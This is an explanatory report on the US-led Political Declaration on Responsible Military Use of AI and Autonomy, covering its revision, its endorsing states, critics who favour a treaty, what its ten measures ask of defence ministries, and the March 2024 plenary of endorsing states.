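# The plenary of states endorsing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

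## How the Declaration was written and which states endorsed it

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, non-binding text on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in February 2023, and a revised version followed that November. The revised version has ten measures, lettered A to J, and six closing commitments. The measures cover subjects such as legal review, testing and training. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, counted 58 endorsing states at the end of 2024. The endorsing states have held one plenary, a meeting of all of them on how to carry out the Declaration, in March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The plan was to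 hold one every year.

### What the text covers and what endorsement means

The Declaration defines AI broadly, as a machine's capacity to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. It describes autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention once activated. "Military AI capabilities" therefore include much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) stressed in a commentary published that November, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that the phrase is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. It also covers payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion software, as well as systems that combine intelligence data or advise commanders. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks,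 a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not.

This breadth set the text apart from the main international talks on the subject, which concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A group of governmental experts holds these talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a clear majority of states want the talks to produce a binding instrument, and the United States is among those opposed.

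A state endorses the Declaration by publicly declaring its support. Steene and Jenks explain that this neither adds to nor changes the state's obligations under international law. The Declaration therefore uses "should" for its ten measures and "will" for its closing commitments, which are to implement the measures, make the state's support public and release "appropriate information" about what it has done. Each government decides what information is appropriate. The Declaration has no deadline, no inspecting body and no penalty for failing to meet the commitments.

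Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, still considers such a text useful. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), she classed the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, a Cold War term for arrangements by which rivals share information to avoid misreading each other. Examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Kahn argues that these arrangements worked because there were many of them, each covering a narrow part of the same problem, and that the Declaration will also need other measures alongside it.

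### The launch in The Hague

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, and 80 states took part in a closed session on the second day. The summit itself produced a Call to Action, which 57 states supported. It committed them to continue a global dialogue and encouraged them to share knowledge and good practice, but gave little detail on either.

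On the same day, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, announced the Declaration in a keynote speech. Sterling, reporting for Reuters, quoted her inviting "all states to join us". According to Just Security, she also described the text as a US document for the time being and said Washington would keep seeking comments on it. The Declaration had twelve specific guidelines, while the Call to Action had general aims, and neither document mentioned the other. China supported the Call to Action but has not endorsed the Declaration.

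Much of the Declaration came from existing policy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO adopted similar ones in 2021, and the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. The United States could therefore promise to follow every guideline from the start. Other governments took longer to commit. In April 2023, *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that the text could "die on the vine" unless the United States worked to bring in its allies. The United States had still not announced any endorsers by 30 October, when the American Journal of International Law published its note.

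### From twelve guidelines to ten measures

The first endorsements came with a renegotiated text. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates that text to 9 November 2023 in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced all twelve guidelines of the February version, so readers can compare the two.

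| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (A) | States should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | States should ensure their armed forces "adopt and implement these principles"; no duty to publish them |
| Law (B) | "Effective steps" so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only"; a new sentence on using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior officials (C) | Oversee "all" high-consequence capabilities | "Effectively and appropriately oversee" such capabilities; no "all" |
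| Bias (D) | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" |
| Care (E) | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Records (F) | Auditable methods, data and documentation | "Transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Training (G) | Users understand a system's limits | The same, plus the risk of automation bias |
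| Defined uses (H) | Explicit, well-defined uses | No change |
| Testing (I) | Monitoring of self-learning systems | Monitoring as one possible way to check that safety features still work |
| Safeguards (J) | Build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut systems down | "Appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over decisions on their use | Nothing |
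| Further talks | Continue them, including on exports of military AI | A closing commitment to continue them; nothing on exports |

The November version kept ten of the twelve February guidelines, each as one measure. It dropped the nuclear statement and moved the promise of further talks to the closing commitments. In February, the opening paragraph required AI in armed conflict to accord with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war (U.S. State Department, 2023). The November paragraph begins more broadly, stating that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

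The best-known account of the revision is Michael Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributed most of the changes to negotiation over single words and judged them either improvements or very minor. Depp considered the loss of the nuclear statement the only serious one. The improvements Depp listed included the mention of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without judging it themselves. The November text includes the commitment to continue discussions among its closing commitments, and the plenary is based on it, although Depp mistakenly wrote that the revision had abandoned it.

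Other changes look less like progress than Depp suggests. In the provision on bias, the revision replaced "deliberate", the Pentagon's word, with "proactive", which NATO members had already accepted. Steene and Jenks quote the Pentagon and NATO principles side by side in their commentary, and the NATO wording is a simpler explanation for the change than Depp's, which is that states want to fix bias before it shows. The addition of "transparent" to the clause on records means more is expected of developers, but the clause now also specifies who may inspect their work. Steene and Jenks point out that it gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to understand or audit anything.

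Depp's article does not discuss the removal of the phrase "human judgment", the duty to publish principles or the line on exports. All three mattered to outsiders. Journalists and foreign governments can check published principles, and exports bring military AI to states that have not endorsed the declaration. The phrase "human judgment" concerned the role of a person in decisions about targets, over which the Geneva talks remain divided. Some of this survives in weaker form, since measure G still expects users to make "context-informed judgments". Overall, the edits made the declaration easier to sign, but they also made it harder to hold governments to what they had endorsed.

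### The statement on nuclear weapons

The February guideline would have had states "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated it as one of the text's main proposals. The United States, Britain and France had already used the same words in a joint paper for the August 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

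According to Depp, the statement was removed because many states considering endorsement thought it would legitimise nuclear weapons. A rule on how to decide to use them implies that such a decision can be legitimate, and a government that rejects the weapons altogether may not want to endorse that. Palayer and Bruun give the same explanation but cite Depp for it, so Depp is the only source, and Depp doesn't name any of the states. Despite this objection, 63 countries adopted a document containing nearly the same sentence at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024.

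Depp counted nuclear command among the most consequential uses of AI and wanted the United States to take the statement to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council instead. Kahn also called for a separate commitment among nuclear powers and thought it could be "an easy win", since the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle. The deletion had a limited practical effect, because those three were the only nuclear-armed states known to have endorsed the Declaration by March 2024 and all had already made the promise. But it removed the prospect of several dozen non-nuclear governments supporting the principle when someone raised it with Russia or China.

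China accepted a version of the American commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This is narrower than the February 2023 guideline, which also covered actions that inform a decision, so software that sorts warning data for a president could fall under the guideline but not the 2024 statement. India and Pakistan, which Depp had listed as silent on the matter, have since made similar statements, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. But the Association found that, as of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not discussing how to implement the principle.

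### The endorsing states

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on 1 November 2023, during the British government's summit on AI safety. The formal launch followed on 13 November. The totals below include the United States.

| Date | Endorsing states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | White House |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| January 2024 | 49 | Kahn |
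| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Breaking Defense |
| 19–20 March 2024 (plenary) | 54 | Akin Gump |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Palayer and Bruun |

Fourteen states joined in the twelve days between the announcement and the launch, and only twelve more in the following thirteen months.

Published figures often differ from these by one or two, mostly because some writers count the United States and others count only the states that joined it. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 states besides the United States, for a total of 32. Harris (2023) spoke of 30 countries the same day in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news article of 22 November, gives a figure of 47, while the State Department had given 46 nine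 days earlier. Either one more state had joined or Vergun added the United States to a total that already included it.

The March 2024 figure of 53 comes from a State Department official quoted in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out 'responsible AI'*. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, reported 54 at the meeting a few days later. In October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks put the number at close to 60 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Neither Kahn nor Palayer and Bruun specify whether their totals include the United States, but they probably do, since the State Department's own running totals of 46 and 53 did.

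The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the press statement for the launch, lists all 45 partners at that date. Including the United States, 36 of the 46 states are in Europe or on its edge, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia. Four are in Africa (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco) and four in the Asia-Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). Canada is the only other North American state, and none are in Latin America. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the summit where Jenkins had announced the text, are on this list but not on the 1 November list. By January, according to Kahn, the endorsers came from all five UN regional groups. The Dominican Republic, Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine had joined by March.

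Of the 46 states at the launch, 29 were NATO members. The alliance then had 31 members, and the two missing were Norway and Poland. Norway had still not signed in March 2024, when Depp urged Washington to make it and the Philippines a priority. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that the list was not the "usual suspects" of the United States and NATO, which is partly right, since it also included less obvious partners such as Malawi and Bahrain.

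China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab states were absent at that date, though Bahrain, Libya and Morocco had endorsed the Declaration. Depp lists Israel and Pakistan among the non-signatories. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* also names Israel, along with Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and none of the three is on the State Department's list of November 2023. Israel's absence matters in practice because its forces already use an AI system, Gospel, to help designate targets. Analysts told Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. China's support for the vaguer Call to Action is consistent with that view.

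### The objection from supporters of a treaty

Arms control groups criticized the Declaration on the day of its launch. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, ranked the Declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The campaign objected that the text did not ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or systems that target human beings, and did not limit where, for how long and with how much force an autonomous weapon may operate. It also called the text a step backwards for the United States, which had backed a joint proposal in Geneva to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

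Others focused on enforcement. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare called the principles comprehensive and commendable, but warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Gizmodo's *Now is not the time for countries to tinker*, said that "flawed political declarations" would "pave the way for a future of automated killing", and wanted Washington to help negotiate new law. In Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*, the government relations manager of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the global effort towards a treaty.

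The timing made the charge somewhat more plausible. A week after the launch, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Asked about that call, the State Department wrote that it was "not the right time" to begin (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023). It said states in Geneva still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so negotiations would probably fail. It added that the Declaration complemented the Geneva talks but was independent of them, because it dealt with military AI in general. A year later, the official who spoke to Breaking Defense similarly argued that disagreement over LAWS would continue and should not stop states from making progress on other matters where they could.

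The record supports Washington on the alleged step backwards. In May 2023, three months after the launch, the United States and six other states submitted draft articles in Geneva that again included prohibitions on certain weapons. There is also little sign that endorsing the Declaration drew governments away from a treaty. The Arms Control Association had named six states as examples of those proposing a binding ban, and three of them, Austria, New Zealand and Spain, later endorsed the Declaration. Austria still tabled the UN General Assembly's resolution on LAWS in 2024.

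Klare's objection is harder to answer, and the American reply does not really address it. The Geneva talks do not cover payroll software or maintenance schedules, so a voluntary text on those does not displace anything. But both the declaration and the Geneva talks cover autonomous weapons. For those weapons, the United States offered voluntary good practice while opposing the start of negotiations on binding rules. It gave disagreement as the reason to wait, though its own opposition was part of that disagreement.

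## What the ten measures ask of a defence ministry

A government that endorses the Declaration has to turn the ten measures into orders, contracts, test plans and training courses. The text gives little guidance on how to do this. The fullest explanation is Steene and Jenks's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, much of which explains why the text includes words such as "appropriate" and "relevant".

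### Where the measures come from

Most of the measures restate the AI Ethical Principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The full text of the principles appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. There are five:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
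- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing continues across its life.
- **Governable:** staff can detect unintended consequences and switch a system off.

Measure D matches Equitable, E matches Responsible, F matches Traceable, H and I match Reliable, and J matches Governable, often in the same words. Measure G expands on Traceable's requirement that personnel understand the technology.

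NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, revised in July 2024, also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The endorsing states that belong to NATO had therefore already accepted much of the Declaration's content. Measures B and C have other American precedents in the Pentagon's legal reviews of weapons and in Directive 3000.09.

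The Declaration does not specify what would prove that a state has carried out a measure. The third column below lists records that a ministry would need as proof.

| Measure | What it asks | Evidence | Wording that leaves the choice to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have the armed forces adopt the measures and act on them | A binding order, with an office in charge of it | No qualifier, but no date either |
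| B | Ensure lawful use; consider using AI to protect civilians | A signed legal review of each system | "Appropriate steps", "such as", "consider" |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | Dated approvals, with names and conditions | "Appropriately", "high-consequence" |
| D | Reduce unintended bias | Error rates by group, place or type of object | "Unintended", "minimize" |
| E | Take care in development, deployment and use | Risk assessments from the start of a project | "Relevant", "appropriate" |
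| F | Let defence staff inspect methods, data and design | Audit rights in contracts; completed audits | "Relevant" |
| G | Train those who use a system or approve its use | Exercise results, including how often users reject wrong outputs | "Sufficiently", "appropriate" |
| H | Define each use and build the system for it | A written statement of permitted uses and limits | No qualifier, but the state writes the definition |
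| I | Test throughout a system's life | Test reports with conditions and error rates; new tests after updates | "Appropriate and rigorous", "critical" |
| J | Prepare for failures | Shutdown drills and incident logs | "Appropriate safeguards", "such as" |

### Adoption and legal review (A and B)

Steene and Jenks take Measure A to mean that endorsement involves work inside the defence ministry as well as a political statement. Britain, an endorsing state, has published a rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936. The Cove cites a version dated 13 November 2024, which requires "appropriate human oversight". Such a document is good evidence that a ministry has adopted principles, but much weaker evidence that units follow them.

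A legal review is only one of the steps a ministry can take under measure B. Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. The measure refers to states' "respective" obligations because governments have joined different treaties, so the same system could pass review in one endorsing state and fail in another. The sentence on protecting civilians requires even less, since a ministry can meet it by considering the idea without acting on it.

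Legal review is easy to confuse with the checks in measures C and I. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates the three as they work in the United States. The Pentagon has conducted legal reviews since 1974 to determine whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. The senior review covers whether an autonomous weapon meets the department's own policy, and testing establishes what the weapon can do. All three draw on much the same evidence, so poor testing weakens both reviews.

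### Senior oversight and Directive 3000.09 (C)

Senior officials already have general authority over their armed forces. Under measure C, they should also oversee the development and deployment of particular AI systems. The measure does not cover use, which Steene and Jenks say falls under measures B, E and G. A commander who starts using a fielded system for a riskier purpose therefore has to consider the law, take care and rely on training, but measure C does not clearly require a senior official to review the system again.

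Steene and Jenks cite the two senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of measure C. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, the Department of Defense requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. A later version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets must go through both reviews again.

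Many weapons do not need these officials' review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms and drones against objects such as incoming missiles. Officials can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

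The directive also covers only weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human can fall outside it, although such software surely counts as high-consequence under measure C. A ministry that copied the American procedure would therefore carry out only part of the measure. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses one remedy, treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would require a new definition in the rules.

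The January 2023 version of the directive replaced one from 2012, and the Pentagon did not revise it in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current and its revision as a proposal under debate, so the 2023 version appears to have remained in force after the deadline.

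People who follow the directive disagree about how much the update matters. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would move too fast to think about the consequences. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) focused on the definitions, which determine whether a weapon needs senior review. Changing them could exempt a whole class of weapons even if the review procedure stayed the same.

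### Bias, care, records and training (D to G)

Steene and Jenks defend the word "unintended" in measure D with an example from personnel management. An army that is short of air defence officers may want its promotion software to favour them, which would be an intended bias. They also explain that the measure says "minimize" because no state could eliminate unintended bias. Both points are reasonable, but the measure does not require a ministry to record in advance which biases it intends, so officials could call a bias deliberate after someone has found it.

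Measure E refers to "relevant" personnel because different people develop, deploy and use a system. Steene and Jenks take the meaning of "appropriate care" from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy on responsible AI, which calls for considering risks from the outset and reducing them while still developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". Under this definition, a project's schedule is a legitimate reason to limit the care taken.

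The measure also omits half of the Pentagon principle behind it, the part that has staff "remaining responsible" for AI. NATO's version adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Declaration's corresponding phrase, about a responsible human chain of command, is in the opening paragraph, which is not one of the measures the endorsing states promised to implement.

Measure F gives access only to a state's own defence personnel, and even they may struggle to get it, since a company that sells a finished model may not want to share its training data. Officials would have to write audit rights into the contract before they buy. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense also requires that the technology and data be "explainable by" relevant personnel. Without that requirement, an auditor could trace every image used in training and still not know why the model mistook a tractor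 for a tank.

Training under measure G is for both the people who operate a system and the commanders who approve its use. Steene and Jenks expect that users who understand a system's capabilities and limits will be less prone to automation bias. That is plausible, but knowing that a machine makes mistakes does not help anyone recognise a particular mistake. Attendance records would therefore be poor evidence of whether the training worked. An exercise with planted errors would be a better test, because instructors could count how many the users caught.

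### Defined uses, testing and safeguards (H to J)

Measure H sets no limit on how broad a "well-defined" use may be, although it has no softening adjective. Steene and Jenks warn that the vaguer the definition, the more likely a system is to do something unintended. Uses are harder to define for general-purpose language models. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and the same models can also draft letters. A ministry would have to define and test each task separately for such a model.

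Measure I requires testing "within" the uses defined under measure H. Steene and Jenks explain that tests should be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. The measure also requires testing throughout a system's life, which is difficult when the software keeps changing. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour significantly, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies that agree to host them, so that review runs alongside development. This could reveal problems earlier, but advisers who depend on a company's invitation might find it hard to report them.

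The Pentagon's Governable principle requires that people be able to switch off a misbehaving system, while measure J gives this ability as an example of an appropriate safeguard. Steene and Jenks say safeguards should match the seriousness of the possible failure and can operate at any stage, including design. Their example is a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong, because a human would react too slowly. A safeguard under measure J can therefore be another autonomous system, which would also need testing.

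### An invented example

In this invented example, a ministry buys a tool that flags military vehicles in drone footage. In tests, it flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The ministry first uses it near a front line, then in a town where a much smaller share of vehicles is military.

| | Near the front | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the footage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
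| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 200 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 950 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Total flags | 1,130 | 386 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 49% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97.7% | 97.9% |

The tool works exactly as well in the town as near the front. But just over half of its flags there are wrong, because the town has fewer military vehicles to find and more civilian ones to mistake for them.

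A defined use (H) could prevent the problem if the ministry writes it narrowly enough. A use defined as "detecting military vehicles in drone footage" covers both places, but one defined as "detecting military vehicles near a front line" excludes the town, so moving the tool there would require a new decision.

Testing (I) helps only if the testers tell the ministry what share of the tool's flags are correct in each place. Overall accuracy is not enough, because the tool classifies a slightly larger share of all vehicles correctly in the town, and a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate in both places. The ministry should also check whether the 2% rate still holds in the town, where the civilian vehicles may look different.

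Near the front, users learn that about five in six flags are correct. If they trust the flags as much in the town and accept every one, they will treat 196 civilian vehicles as military. If their training (G) has taught them to check each flag, and they reject nine in ten of the false ones, that number falls to about 20.

A shut-off (J) is useful only if someone notices that the tool is failing. If analysts check 50 flags from each area against other intelligence, they should find about 42 correct near the front and about 25 in the town. A rule to suspend the tool whenever fewer than 35 are correct would almost always stop it in the town and very rarely near the front.

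The Declaration does not specify whether 84% is good enough, or 49%. That depends on what happens after the tool flags a vehicle. If an analyst then checks the footage, 49% may be acceptable, because the tool has cut the number of vehicles to check from 10,000 to 386. If a missile strike follows, even 84% could be disastrous. Steene and Jenks's principle that rigour should rise with the consequences is broadly right, but each state decides how much rigour a given consequence requires. Two endorsing states could therefore read the same test report, make opposite decisions and both claim to have followed measure I.

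### What endorsing states promised to publish

The first two of the six closing commitments, on implementing the measures and on publicity, concern a state's own conduct. Under the other four, states will work with others by supporting other efforts towards responsible use, continuing discussions among themselves, promoting and refining the measures or adding new ones, and encouraging the rest of the world to adopt them.

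Outsiders can easily check whether a state has made its support public, but it is harder to judge whether it has released appropriate information on implementation. The U.S. State Department's text sets no deadline or form for reports, so a government that publishes nothing can maintain that nothing was appropriate to publish. It may have a good reason, since an enemy could use detailed test results to learn how to fool a system.

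More openness would solve only part of the problem. Readers would have no agreed standard for judging a state's published error rates, and a published policy alone would not show what its forces do in practice. Public failures do not by themselves show whether a state has followed the measures either. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. To judge whether the United States had neglected a measure, an outsider would need to know whether an AI system had used that data, how the Pentagon had tested the system and what its users had checked.

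The United States wrote the first draft of the Declaration and publishes more of its rules than most governments, but outsiders cannot tell how it applies them. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Human Rights Watch. This could mean that the Pentagon was developing no such weapons or that the exemptions covered all of them. After the 2023 revision, and less than three weeks before the Declaration's formal launch, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

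Congress has considered requiring more disclosure. The Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA database summarises a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and give its reasons. A Senate committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its safety testing with Congress. Neither proposal would give other endorsing states a right to see the information.

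## The March 2024 plenary and its three working groups

The plenary was the first of the talks that the endorsing states had promised one another. At the launch in November 2023, the United States committed to convening "a regular dialogue among endorsing states", as quoted by Steene and Jenks, beginning in the first quarter of 2024. Early that year, Horowitz spoke of a "potential plenary session in the first half of 2024", and neither the Pentagon nor the State Department would explain the apparent delay, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. The states met on 19 and 20 March, just within the original deadline.

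### Who came and what they discussed

The State Department and the Department of Defense organised the meeting and co-hosted it with the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, a research centre in the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy in College Park. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military* gives the attendance as 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 46 of the countries were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers that had not endorsed the Declaration. One government endorsed it during the meeting, which brought the total to 54, so about eight endorsing states did not attend. Neither account names the absent states or the observers. Turnout exceeded the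 forecast a State Department official had given Breaking Defense a week earlier, which was just over 100 people from at least 42 endorsing states.

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, deterrence and stability, gave the opening keynote. Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, plans and capabilities, gave the keynote on the second day. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense afterwards that both departments wanted the Declaration to be "not just a piece of paper", and that the work was meant to build states' ability to meet the standards they had accepted.

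Several governments, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, described how they were turning the measures into policy. Ukraine was already using AI in a war, and Mortelmans singled out its experience as something the United States could learn from. The sessions were closed, and the public accounts give the subject of these briefings but not what was said in them.

More is known about a discussion with Ted Lieu, a California congressman who co-chaired the House of Representatives' new bipartisan task force on AI. Lieu said that algorithms "are not designed to seek the truth" but to return the most popular response. That loosely describes a chatbot, but it is a poor description of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. His point about trust still applies to both. If nobody can trace how a system reached its answer, its users have little basis for relying on it.

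Unintended bias came up repeatedly over the two days. According to the University of Maryland's account, a biased system may discriminate by gender, race or religion, and it may also mistake noncombatants for combatants, with deadly results. A ministry would have to look for these two harms in different places. Personnel records might reveal that promotion software disfavours women, but only images from the area of operations would show that a targeting aid misidentifies local civilians.

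### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The most practical item on the agenda was the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide meant to help officials apply the Pentagon's AI principles to projects. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had released it to the public in November 2023. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, took the delegates through it and answered questions. On a panel a few days later, he described the problem as getting from high-level principles to processes, benchmarks and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

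The Declaration lacks this, and a shared toolkit could fill some of the gap without new negotiation. Ministries with few AI specialists could also adapt the American material for free. Johnson reported "incredibly positive feedback" from allies, who liked how much of the material was open.

That is the developer's own account of how the toolkit was received. Seven months later, Hicks said that allies, other US agencies and leading technology companies were using the Pentagon's responsible-AI resources, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), but her remarks as reported did not name any of them. Even if many allies use the toolkit, the Declaration may not be the reason. The Chief Digital and AI Office also runs the AI Partnership for Defense, a separate group of like-minded countries that share good practice on AI ethics,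 and at least one state that endorsed the Declaration, Germany, is also a member of that group.

The toolkit's prominence also raised the question of whose practices the states were sharing. Breaking Defense reported that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach. Mortelmans denied that the United States wanted to impose its standards on countries with other strategic cultures and less technology, and Stewart said the country had no "monopoly on good ideas". The imbalance was probably unavoidable at a first meeting, because few other governments had comparable material.

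### Why the plenary took this form

The organisers limited the plenary to governments and kept the press out. Stewart defended this format, saying it let governments talk to each other about the difficulties they were having, whereas the United Nations brings together all countries on all subjects and the REAIM summits include activists and other non-governmental groups. This argument has some merit, since few officials will admit in public that a system failed its tests. The delegations included diplomats, military officers and people from national science and technology agencies. The State Department official who spoke to Breaking Defense before the meeting thought the invitation itself had been useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with military AI.

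Outsiders, however, could not tell whether anyone had been candid. Companies, which build much of the technology, had no seat either. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report that reproduces the views of 31 member states, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the private sector largely drives innovation in AI and that much of the expertise lies outside governments.

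Holding the plenary at a university was partly a response to this. Stewart told the delegates that a campus doing technical research on AI was a more fitting place to start than "a more traditional diplomatic setting", and the State Department meant the choice to symbolise partnership beyond government. Paul Lopata, a scientist at a university laboratory that works for government clients, described research there, including a field experiment in which several AI agents exchanged information and worked together. But a talk by the host's staff did not give independent researchers or manufacturers a part in the work.

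Other governments also cared about who took part. In its submission to Guterres's report, Egypt warned that separate initiatives could produce "a fragmented policy framework or competing processes", and wanted them all brought under the United Nations. Fourteen states attended as observers without having to endorse anything, which weakens the complaint a little but doesn't resolve it, because they had no part in writing the text that the meeting was there to carry out.

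Egypt also objected to treating all military uses of AI together. It wanted governments to concentrate on autonomous weapons, target selection and command and control, and to spend less time on logistics and surveillance, which it considered less disruptive. The State Department official had argued for a broad scope to Breaking Defense, saying that legal review, training and auditable methods are sound practice "whether it's in the back office or on the battlefield". The broad scope also gave poorer countries a reason to come, because they could "get ahead of the issue" before buying military AI.

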